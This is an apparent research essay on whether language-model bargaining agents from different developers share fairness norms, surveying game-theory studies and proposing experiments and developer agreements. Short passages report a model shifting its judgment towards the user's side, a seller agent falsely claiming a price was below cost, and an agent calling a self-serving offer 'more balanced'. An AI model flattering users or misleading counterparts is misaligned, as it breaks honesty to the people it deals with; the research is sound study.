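Agents from separate reinforcement learning runs start with nothing in common, so they can easily develop different conventions. Language models, however, learn from much of the same human writing. If they all learned one division rule from it, two companies could build negotiators without consulting each other and still avoid the clash of norms that Stastny and colleagues fear from agents trained separately.

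### Why shared text might not be enough

Language models from different developers might agree on what is fair because they learn to predict largely the same human writing. When people write about sharing a bill or a prize, they often split it equally, so the models should all pick up that habit. Developers then adjust their models in further rounds of training, called post-training, partly by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. Raters tend to like answers that sound fair and cooperative, so this stage might also push all models the same way.

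Human writing contains conflicting ideas of fairness, including Nash's axioms and the objections to them, and the claims of unions and employers who each call their own figure fair. Developers also use different raters and different written principles to train their models. Whoever deploys a model in a negotiation also tells it whose side it is on.

Two models that learn from the same conflicting text may or may not agree on what is fair, depending on how they handle the conflict. Suppose the text favours an equal split in 60% of similar cases and a split by contribution in 40%. If each model independently reproduces that mixture, they choose the same principle 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If both always give the more common answer, they always match. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, cite evidence that post-training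 narrows the range of a model's answers. This narrowing helps two models agree if they settle on the same answer, but models that used to match half the time may never match if they settle on different ones.

### Finding the same answer

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often two models give the same answer to an open question. In November 2025 they asked 16 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to name a city, a colour, a number and nine other things. They put the same questions to 301 people. In one version any valid answer would do, in another an answer earned a reward only if it matched an unseen partner's, and in a third only if it differed.

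| How often two answers matched | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer would do | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching earned the reward | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing earned the reward | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Different models gave matching answers far more often than people did, even when they had no reason to. They also changed their answers to make matching easier, choosing the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when they could choose any number and in 78.8% when they had to match. This is good evidence that models from different developers share focal points and can find them by reasoning.

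Even so, different models failed to give the same answer 47% of the time in a task where only matching counted. In bargaining, A and B also care which split they both name, so a shared sense of which split stands out would have to outweigh each side's interest in a different one.

### Equal shares as the default

If language models share an idea of a fair division, it is probably an equal split. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025), eight models from eight developers played the dictator game ten times with each of ten wordings of the instructions. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all now old. Most of the eight typically gave away half, whereas people give about 28% on average. When a model departed from an equal split, it usually gave more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B tended to keep more for itself.

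The researchers then varied the system prompt, the instructions a deployer gives a model before any user's request. Four of the eight prompts were blank or very short and mostly made little difference. The other four came from real products. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, markedly more generous, while Claude's prompt had no significant effect. Gemini also gave away much more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Two firms that deploy the same model in different products could therefore have negotiators that divide money differently, even if neither firm wrote anything about fairness.

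A deliberate instruction can move the default much further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gave away 46.4% of the money under a neutral prompt. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as "generous" and 22.1% when "selfish" replaced "generous". They also identified features of the model's internal activity that differed between these two conditions. Strengthening or weakening these features under a neutral prompt moved its giving up or down. The same adjustment changed what the model offered in the ultimatum game and the least it would accept.

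Models also lean towards equality when they decide for other people. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 208 medical cases, each with two defensible options. When one option represented the just use of scarce resources, the models chose it 57–70% of the time, more often than options representing any other ethical principle. They mostly understood justice as equal distribution and gave less weight to who needed treatment most. In these cases, equality meant not letting one patient's expensive treatment take an outsized share of the budget, which is quite different from splitting a sum of money in half.

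The models differed very little in how often they chose each principle. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the association between the model and the principle it chose was 0.067. The association between the type of decision-maker (a committee, a medical team or an individual) and the principle was 0.504, but this figure is hard to interpret because nearly all the cases about scarce resources involved committees. The figure for models is more reliable because every model saw the same cases, though models with similar overall totals may still have disagreed about particular patients.

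### The same ranking, different thresholds

A negotiator needs both a preferred principle of fairness and a point at which it will refuse a division. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested where models put that point, using 1,500 judgments that 150 people had already made about the same divisions. Each question described four people sharing ten items that they valued differently, and asked one of them either whether their share was acceptable or whether they would like to swap with somebody else.

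Such a division can be fair by several criteria. It is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. It is proportional if each of the four values their own bundle at a quarter of the total or more. Weaker criteria allow a shortfall of about one item. Models and people ranked the criteria in the same order, with envy-free divisions first, proportional ones second and the weaker ones last, but they differed greatly in how much they would accept. The table shows how often they called a share acceptable when it met the proportional criterion or one of two weaker ones.

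| | Saw only their own bundle | Saw everyone's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |

The last three rows show the models with the most advanced reasoning. Although they come from three developers, they all accepted only 14–19% of these shares once they could see every bundle, apparently because somebody else's bundle was better. This is some evidence that capable models converge, but on a standard that most people don't apply. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the test, predicted people's judgments less well than the much smaller Phi-4.

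Two agents with the same strict standard can still fail to reach a deal, because goods that can't be cut up may have no envy-free division. If two people both want the same painting, whoever doesn't get it envies the other. Han and colleagues warn that a model holding out for a stronger guarantee may block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted. The danger is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure it, because a model lost nothing by calling a share unacceptable. It might still take that share if the alternative were nothing.

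The swap results are more encouraging. When a swap would leave both sides at least as well off, every model accepted it more than 80% of the time, while people accepted it less than half the time. Many people accepted swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but most models never did. Agents like these should be good at dividing the money left over when both sides make modest claims, but they wouldn't give way when their claims conflict.

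### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers more models and games than any of these studies. This April 2026 comparison includes 25 models from seven developers, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models made 826,990 decisions in 38 games, including auctions, guessing contests, the prisoner's dilemma and the demand game.

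The models behaved much alike in competitive games and coordination games. The coefficient of variation (the spread between models divided by their average) was 0.06 for how often they coordinated and 0.11 for how many steps ahead they reasoned about other players. They differed greatly in social dilemmas, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages, was 1.77, where 0.8 counts as large.

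The rates also changed sharply from one generation to the next, and in opposite directions:

| Model line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google Flash | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

A company that tested its negotiator on one version of a model could find that an upgrade behaved quite differently. These findings will also become less useful as models change, and none of the studies tested the leading models released in the autumn of 2026.

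Some of the spread in cooperation comes from the experiment's design. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination of game and opponent, while most of the cheaper models also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, so its average could be much lower against a different set of opponents. The contrast with GPT-5 Nano would remain, because that model cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. This problem doesn't affect the changes in the table, because all six models took part in the same version of the experiment.

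Affonso's two main findings are weak evidence about which division rules models follow. All the usual rules favour mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects may be maximising its own payoff rather than following a different rule. Two models can also have the same coordination rate even though one always gives way to its partner and the other always gets the outcome it prefers.

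The bargaining games in the set are more relevant. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the money, close to the human average of 40%, and in the demand game they claimed 32–41%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and claimed more. In matches between different models, average claims ranged from 32% to 51% and were unrelated to how cooperative a model was elsewhere. Claims in that range would rarely add up to more than the total. Two claims of 41% would leave 18% of the money unallocated, and two claims of 51% would exceed the total by only 2%. But these are averages from a standard game with interchangeable positions, so the models had little to disagree about.

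### What pretraining and post-training contribute

Affonso suggests that the similarities come from the mathematics and logic in the models' common training text, and the differences from each developer's post-training. The pattern fits this explanation, but all 25 models had already been post-trained, so the data can't confirm it.

According to *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), a model that sounds impartial may be reasoning impartially, averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of the institutions that wrote most of that text, or using the language that post-training rewarded. All four produce similar prose but have different implications for bargaining. An attitude that comes from training text that developers share should appear in every developer's models, while one that comes from post-training will be common only as long as developers reward the same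 things. To test where an attitude comes from, Neuman proposes comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions.

Shapira and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of models in 120 pairs. They gave each version the record of a game up to the point where a real person had to decide, then checked which version's probabilities better matched what people did. In alternating-offer bargaining over a sum of money, the base version predicted better in 75 comparisons and the post-trained version in 4. In price negotiations, the counts were 25 and 1. The post-trained versions were better at predicting one-shot games and the opening round of longer ones, where people behave more as theory predicts.

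Pretraining therefore seems to teach models how people actually bargain, including how they retaliate, and post-training seems to shift them towards how people think one should behave. That would help explain why post-trained models give away half in the dictator game, whereas people give 28%. This evidence is indirect, though, because a model can predict that people will be stubborn without being stubborn itself. Shapira and colleagues also didn't measure whether post-training makes models from different developers more alike.

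Other evidence on that point is mixed. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini all give more benevolent answers than people do, and attributes this to post-training. Translating the questions into Chinese changed the size of the bias but never its direction. So three developers, two Chinese and one American, seem to have shifted their models in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026), however, compared base and post-trained models on conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Post-training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to put personal preferences first, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

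Developers may thus agree that a model should be kind and still disagree about what it should do when two respectable principles, such as two division rules, conflict. None of these studies compares how base and post-trained versions of a model themselves divide a sum, which would be the most direct test.

### From a shared default to a deal

Even if every model favoured equal division, that would settle only the cases in which the parties' positions are interchangeable, which nearly every division rule already settles. In other cases, the parties must first decide what to equalise. For A and B, equal dollars, equal fractions of the most each side could hope for and equal gains in utility are three different divisions. If A's agent argues for equal fractions and B's for equal gains, their claims conflict, even though both sincerely say they want equality.

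The same difficulty arises when there is no sum to halve. In the lopsided Bach or Stravinsky game, players can equalize their payoffs by going to Stravinsky or their chances by tossing a coin. People in Roth and Malouf's experiments similarly had to choose between equal chips and equal money, and their choice depended on what they knew. A pair of language models might handle such cases well, since Ballestero and colleagues found them good at working out which answer a partner would expect. But the dictator game doesn't show which kind of equality they would choose, because it has only one obvious kind when there is a single sum of money and no other information.

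A model may also apply a different standard once it has to make a deal. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question mostly determined the criterion they used. The models tended to check whether a share was proportional or envy-free when asked if it was acceptable, but when asked whether to swap, they reasoned mainly about their own payoff in 65–97% of cases, unless the division was already envy-free. Negotiating is closer to deciding whether to swap, so a model that gives a principled answer about fairness in a survey could still bargain out of self-interest.

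A model's judgment of a dispute can also depend on which side the user is on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 60 disputes, in which the user called one side "mine" and the other "theirs" and asked which the model would support. The researchers then swapped the labels. Qwen2.5-7B shifted towards the user's side in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average, but leaned the other way in a minority of disputes. The average shift was 3.42 standard deviations for Qwen and 1.18 for GPT-4.1, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large.

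If both parties to a dispute consulted the same copy of such a model, each could conclude that it was in the right. This resembles the self-serving bias in the lawsuit experiments. Identical training does not prevent it, because the bias comes from the side the model is on.

An agent with a formal duty to one party may be even more partial. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Next-80B, when told to represent one group, voted against all 83 offers that would have left its group with fewer points. The group may want exactly that from its representative, and the votes don't show that the model would change its principles to suit its client. The test with the 60 disputes doesn't show this either, because it asked models to pick a side, not a division rule. But an agent that already favours its client could still easily justify a larger claim,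 because its training text contains a respectable argument for almost any split.

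## What happens when language-model agents bargain with each other

An agent that readily finds reasons to favour its client becomes a problem when it bargains with another agent that does the same. AI agents already bargain with each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when about seventy people let Claude agents buy and sell for them in a market run by Anthropic. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

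Researchers have also run thousands of experimental negotiations between language models, and many failed. To attribute a failure to disagreement about fairness, they would need to show that the two agents followed different division rules and would have reached a deal under a shared one. Nearly all the experiments vary something other than the agents' division rules.

### Fair-minded and aggressive drivers

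In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, divide the space on a road. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, both agents sent a message and claimed a share of the road. They had a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road, and each round of delay cut the deal's value by 10%. The researchers told each agent either to get as much of the road as possible or to seek a division fair to both groups.

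| Agents told to be fair | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 31% |
| Only the human drivers' agent | 63% |
| Only the self-driving cars' agent | 85% |
| Both | 99.6% |

Of the 1,080 negotiations, 750 (69.4%) ended in agreement. These results show that goals matter a great deal, but an agent told to grab as much as it can is being greedy, not following a rival division rule. The fair-minded pairs had no definition of fairness to follow, and two copies of one model probably understood the word in much the same way.

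Other details also suggest that a clash of principles wasn't the cause of the disagreements. When the two groups had equally dense traffic, an equal split and a split in proportion to traffic were identical, so the agents had less to argue about. Yet they agreed only 57.5% of the time, compared with about 71% when the densities differed. In one failed negotiation, the two claims added up to 105% of the road in the first round and 142% in the fifth. An agent applying a fixed rule would have repeated its claim, since the traffic hadn't changed.

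In half the negotiations, both agents received facts about traffic, including that human drivers need larger gaps between cars. When only the human drivers' agent was fair-minded, these facts lowered the agreement rate from 70.4% to 54.8%. This drop might involve a principle, as the facts may have given that agent a sincere argument based on need, but this is a guess because they made little difference in the other pairings.

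Zhou and colleagues say the patterns in the conversations are descriptive, not causal. In all 330 failed negotiations, at least one agent responded to criticism or pressure by raising its claim. This happened in only 20 of the successful ones. However, failed negotiations ran for all five rounds, which gave the agents more opportunities to raise their claims.

The agents also lost little by failing to agree. If they reached no deal, the rules divided the whole road in proportion to traffic, with the same discount as a deal in the fifth round. An agent that expected more from this fallback than from the other side's last offer had good reason to reject that offer. A and B, who get nothing if they fail to agree, have much more reason to concede.

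### Ethical frameworks in a hospital

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, came closer to varying the rule. Two agents had three rounds to debate how a hospital should divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery among eight patients. One agent could draw on a philosophical text for its assigned framework, such as Mill for utilitarianism or Rawls for putting the worst-off first. The researchers tested six frameworks on 50 groups of patients, with two kinds of opponent, in 600 debates.

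The opponent either had no assigned framework or had instructions to favour patients by race, age, sex, wealth and citizenship, so a utilitarian agent never debated a Rawlsian one. The debates also couldn't fail for lack of agreement, because each agent submitted its own final allocation and lost nothing if the two differed. Chaki and colleagues report no agreement rate, but some pairs clearly still disagreed widely. In the Rawlsian agent's final allocations, the worst-served patient received on average 59% of the kinds of care they needed, compared with 6% in its biased opponent's.

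The agents also probably did not follow their assigned frameworks. Against an opponent without a framework, the utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure it was supposed to maximise, while the prioritarian agent, whose framework gives extra weight to benefits for the disadvantaged, scored 5.54. The prioritarian agent also protected the worst-off patient better than the Rawlsian agent did. So giving a model a text by Mill is not enough to make it bargain like a utilitarian.

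In the one debate that Chaki and colleagues reproduce at length, the agents agreed on the beds and the ventilator by the second round. But their final plans gave out 50 and 53 units of a medicine when the hospital had only 45. Both plans failed because of arithmetic errors rather than incompatible claims.

Chaki and colleagues attribute the lack of full agreement to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. But the theorem doesn't rule out two particular agents agreeing on how to treat eight particular patients. A shared rule or a concession by one side would be enough.

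### The cost of splitting everything equally

If agents from every developer shared a norm of equal division, they would avoid some clashes but could still waste much of what they were dividing. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) designed a game for *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* in which two agents take resources such as wood and stone from a common pool to complete private projects. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their requests at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool contains, both get nothing for that round, as in the demand game. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs.

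Both agents requested the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the highest possible total reward. Suppose the pool holds 6 wood and 6 stone. One agent's project needs 4 wood and 2 stone, the other's needs 2 wood and 4 stone, and each project is worth 50 points. If both agents take 3 of each material, neither can finish and both get nothing, whereas dividing the materials according to need would give them 50 points each. An equal division of materials can therefore prevent an equal division of rewards, much as dividing chips equally gave players unequal amounts of money in Roth and Malouf's experiments.

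Equal splits were not clearly worse than the agents' other outcomes. They missed the highest total in 48.8% of cases, compared with about 48% for all rounds, averaged over all pairings and including rounds in which the agents requested too much. Only 6.1% of all rounds were equal splits that missed the highest total.

Yao and colleagues also tested one of the mixed pairs with both agents able to see each other's projects from the start. Equal splits that lowered the total reward fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%, and the average total reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum. This suggests that the agents split things equally partly because they didn't know what the other side needed. But they didn't reach the highest total any more often, and they became more likely to stick with an early plan that could have been better.

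The scoring favours the division rule that maximises the agents' combined points. In the most competitive games, the highest total was about what one agent could earn alone. A result of 100 points for one agent and nothing for the other could therefore count as optimal, while 45 points each would count as a failure, even though the equal split is better under both the Nash and egalitarian rules. Some of the supposedly crude equal splits may have been reasonable choices under another rule.

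The agents could have taken turns receiving the higher reward, which would have combined a high total with equal shares over several rounds, but they rarely did. The agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases.

The agents requested too much in 15.7% of rounds, but different ideas of fairness probably explain few of these failures. A language model that labelled the transcripts judged that in 41.7% of them an agent had abandoned a plan agreed in conversation. Pairs of different models also often did better than two copies of one model. In the most competitive games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini requested too much in 10.6% of rounds when paired together, compared with 30.0% and 22.7% when each played a copy of itself. If models from different developers had incompatible norms, the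 mixed pairs should have done worse. However, the games gave both agents equally good prospects, so most division rules would have produced similar splits.

### Bach or Stravinsky without a coin

Two copies of one model presumably share whatever sense of fairness the model has. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such copies coordinate when they can't communicate. They told each copy that the other player was the same model, and the two copies then made one choice each, at the same time.

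One of the games was the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. If the payoffs are (3, 2) for one concert and (2, 3) for the other, players who randomise independently in the equilibrium proportions choose different concerts 52% of the time and average 1.2 each. The researchers scored this kind of benchmark as 0, the highest total payoff as 1 and the lowest as −1.

Copies of GPT-5.6 Luna did much better than chance in this game, scoring between 0.47 and 0.60. Several small open-weight models did much worse. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, which means its copies almost always went to different concerts.

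Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning helps when players need to make the same choice but hurts when they need to take different roles. If both copies insist on their favourite concert, they end up at different concerts, and the same happens if both give way. A shared division rule can't help, because all four rules rate the two concerts equally. The copies need a shared coin flip or some other way to break the tie.

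In *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents played a similar game for ten rounds, with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10) and no messages. Taking turns would have earned each agent an average of 8.5 per round. The researchers tested four models, all now old, with prompts in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Agents with French prompts coordinated more than the others, whichever model they ran on. Telling agents that they were selfish sharply lowered their payoffs. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

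In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), the same team then let agents exchange a message before each choice. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick coordinated less overall when they could communicate, even though an agent could have proposed taking turns. Llama, however, did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese. The confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers say the differences need further study.

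In both experiments, the two agents in a pair received prompts in the same language. The results therefore show that language can change how a pair behaves, but not whether an agent prompted in French would clash with one prompted in Arabic. Testing mixed-language pairs would be an easy next step and would more closely resemble bargaining between firms from different countries.

### Agreement without a fair or efficient deal

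Counting agreements can make bargaining look more successful than it is. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in trading, haggling and auctions. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and varied only how much each agent knew about the other side.

In the haggling game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of one item. The balance score in the table is four times the product of the two sides' shares of the gain, so an even split scores 1 and a 94%–6% split scores about 0.23.

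| Pair of identical agents | Knew only that a deal was possible | Knew both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, four messages: agreement | 70% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.1, four messages: balance of the deals | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages: agreement | 80% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages: balance of the deals | 0.89 | 0.17 |

More information led to more deals, but the deals were much less even. Other models behaved differently. Longer conversations often helped. When both sides knew everything, Claude Opus 5.5's balance score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

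The experiment also varies which agent makes the offer. With two messages and full information, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the only offer but got 0.4% when the buyer made it. An agent committed to equal shares would have received about half in either position. GPT-5.1 asked for nearly everything when making the offer and settled for almost nothing when receiving it, as the standard theory of the ultimatum game predicts. Its instructions were to maximise its own gain, so this doesn't show what it would do if told to be fair.

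Agents sometimes used the language of fairness. In one trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, an agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it would have raised that agent's share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy objected, and they settled on a more even exchange. It is encouraging that the objection worked, but the agents were disputing a misleading claim rather than two sincerely held ideas of fairness. Erdogan and colleagues chose the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make or challenge such claims.

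The researchers also paired four models from different developers. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. It later rejected 26 for the same stated reason, although that price would have produced a gain of 3.6 for the seller and 0.6 for the buyer. The talks failed because the seller refused a profitable price. The researchers warn that this example does not show that the seller intended to deceive the buyer or that the false claim influenced the buyer.

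Private information seems to be an obstacle when there is little to gain from a deal. In those cases, revealing both agents' limits raised the scores of all six mixed pairings by 8 to 78 points, on a 100-point version of the balance score that counts failed talks as zero. When there was a lot to gain, revealing the limits lowered the scores of the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points. These comparisons don't test the effect of disagreement about fairness, because they didn't vary the division rules.

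An agent's weaknesses also depend on its opponent. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had nine language-model variants and several simpler programs divide items that they valued differently, then analyzed the choice of which agent to send as a game itself. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of total welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. This fits the earlier finding that flexible agents lose out to stubborn ones, although a program can be stubborn without having any idea of fairness.

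Agreement is also common in AgenticPay, a benchmark that Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Chats to Markets*. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental, and range from one buyer and one seller to markets with many of each. The agents read product descriptions and pictures, and negotiate the price and other terms.

These other terms can make a deal better for both sides. Suppose the right to return an item is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $3. If they add this right to the contract and raise the price by $6, the buyer gains $4 and the seller gains $3. Agents that argue only over the price miss these gains.

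Despite high agreement rates, the best of the five models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100. The average score was 5.7 points lower in markets with many participants than between one buyer and one seller. The low scores suggest that the agents often settled for poor contracts, though the scores also reward speed and so don't directly measure the share of available value captured. Liu and colleagues say the agents failed to discover what the other side wanted and to trade one term against another. These failures can happen even when both sides have the same idea of fairness.

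### Changing only the division rule

None of these experiments varies the agents' division rules while keeping their ability, information and goals the same. The 2021 cross-play experiments did this with small learning agents, and a similar test with language models would be fairly simple.

Researchers could put two copies of one capable model in the positions of A and B and show both agents both utility functions. Each agent would be told to get its client a deal and to treat a stated rule as the standard of fairness, and only that rule would vary. The four rules from the opening section give 16 pairings. The agents share a rule in four of them, their claims add up to more than $100 in six, and their claims add up to less than $100 in the other six.

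Pairings in which the two agents' claims leave money over are a valuable control. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, their claims cannot both be met, but if they swap rules, both can. The models, information and two rules are the same in both cases. If talks fail much more often in the first case, incompatible claims are the likely cause. The agents may instead be confused by having different instructions if talks fail equally often in both.

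A further control would give the agents bare targets instead of rules, such as $66.67 for A and $38.20 for B, without mentioning fairness. If they failed to agree just as often, their stubbornness about numbers would be enough to explain the failures, without any effect from the fairness principles.

Before the agents meet, each should calculate what its rule gives both sides, once from A's position and once from B's. The hospital debates show why this is necessary. The researchers should also record talks that break down and money left unclaimed. They should score each deal under all four rules so that the choice of measure doesn't favour one side.

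With about 140 negotiations per pairing, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15%. All 16 pairings would take 2,240 negotiations, fewer than the 2,880 rounds that Yao and colleagues ran. Researchers could then change one thing at a time by letting the agents talk, hiding some of the utilities or replacing one copy with another developer's model. If a mixed pair with identical rules failed more often than two copies of the same model, the extra failures would have to come from some other difference between the models.

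## Whether developers should agree on default bargaining norms

Developers could prevent some clashes between their agents by agreeing beforehand on how the agents should bargain. Torges argued for this in 2021, saying that developers are better placed to agree than the more capable systems they will build later, mainly because they know less. A future system may be able to work out which norm favours it, whereas developers today can only guess what their systems will want and what their bargaining positions will be. Developers can still be fairly sure that a breakdown in bargaining would be harmful.

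### How ignorance helps

Suppose two developers must each choose between norms X and Y. One norm will favour the first developer's systems and the other will favour the second's, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky. If the developers choose different norms, both get nothing. The table shows their average payoffs, with the first developer's listed first.

| Chance that X favours the first developer | Both choose X | Both choose Y | Different norms |
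|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| 60% | 2.6, 2.4 | 2.4, 2.6 | 0, 0 |
| 50% | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

When both developers know who gains from each norm, each is better off by 1 if its own norm prevails. If they are only 60% sure, the expected difference shrinks to 0.2, and at 50% it disappears. They then have a pure coordination problem, which they can solve just by talking.

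In the lopsided game, with payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky, a developer with even odds of being on either side expects 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. Both developers therefore prefer Bach, so they also agree on a norm in this case, the utilitarian one. The developer that ends up with 1 would have received 2 from Stravinsky, but it has no reason to abandon the agreement alone, because it would then get nothing. Torges concludes that such agreements are largely self-enforcing, at least outside repeated dealings.

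Torges adds that human negotiators tend to care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting the larger share, and that they rarely know the full range of efficient deals. He quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who thought that negotiators in this position explore possible deals instead of refusing to compromise, though they may miss some gains.

The argument from ignorance was probably stronger in 2021 than it is now, since companies already deploy agents that bargain. A firm that builds agents only for retailers knows they will always be selling. But a developer whose model serves both buyers and sellers has little reason to favour either side, however much it knows. For example, Claude agents were on both sides of every deal in Anthropic's market experiment. Agreement should therefore be easiest among developers of general-purpose models, and hardest among firms or states that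 expect to stay on one side of the bargain.

Torges expects a developer that is clearly behind to adapt to the leader's norm, but in a close race each may fix its norm before seeing the other's. Developers could avoid incompatible norms by building one joint system. Torges thinks that would be safer, but he knows of no rivals who merged their projects just to solve a coordination problem. Rivals usually agree on a standard instead, which is easier.

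### What developers could share

The most direct option is for developers to agree on a common welfare function and a policy for recognising and punishing departures from it. The 2021 cross-play experiments suggest that this would help, since scores fell sharply when agents had different functions. But a modern model may represent its division rule only implicitly, in patterns learned during training, so Torges expects developers to agree on features of training, such as rewards and practice environments.

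*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes software that proposes deals using a built-in division rule. The software uses a diffusion model, which refines random numbers step by step into a proposed pair of utilities. In the last steps, a correction pushes the proposal towards a larger product of gains and away from anything either side would find worse than no deal. On artificial problems, the system scored 99.45% on a measure of closeness to the Nash solution, where a perfect solver would score 100%. On two sets of real human negotiations, it scored 54% and 89%.

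Later in 2026, Singh criticised the Nash rule in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* because it neither guarantees each side a proportional share nor limits the gap between their utilities. His new system pursues both aims, with total welfare at most 3% lower than under the Nash rule. So two systems by the same lead author could propose different divisions of the same goods, and systems from developers who never consult each other could easily differ at least as much.

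Developers could instead share a procedure for settling disputes. One that Torges mentions is collaborative game specification, which works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its model of the situation, including the options and what they are worth.
2. An agreed method combines the reports into one game.
3. An agreed rule selects an outcome of that game.

A default norm of disclosing preferences would help when two agents apply the same rule to different facts, as when A misjudges how much B values money. But it would also give each agent a reason to misreport its preferences. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) proposes safeguards that would make misreporting harder, including basic disclosure rules, negotiation logs that others can audit and a limited duty to explain offers.

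Developers could also give the same instructions to the people who rate agents' behaviour during training. Suppose raters at one company approve of an agent that offers B $33.33, while raters at another approve of one that refuses anything below $38.20. The two companies are then training their agents to clash, perhaps without knowing it. Common instructions could prevent this without the companies having to share any code.

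Written guidelines for the models would take even less effort, but a model may not follow them closely, as the hospital debates showed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that language-model agents could make commitments to each other in terms of values, which cover more situations than a list of promised actions. Two agents could still commit to "fairness" and mean different rules by it, so the guideline would have to be specific.

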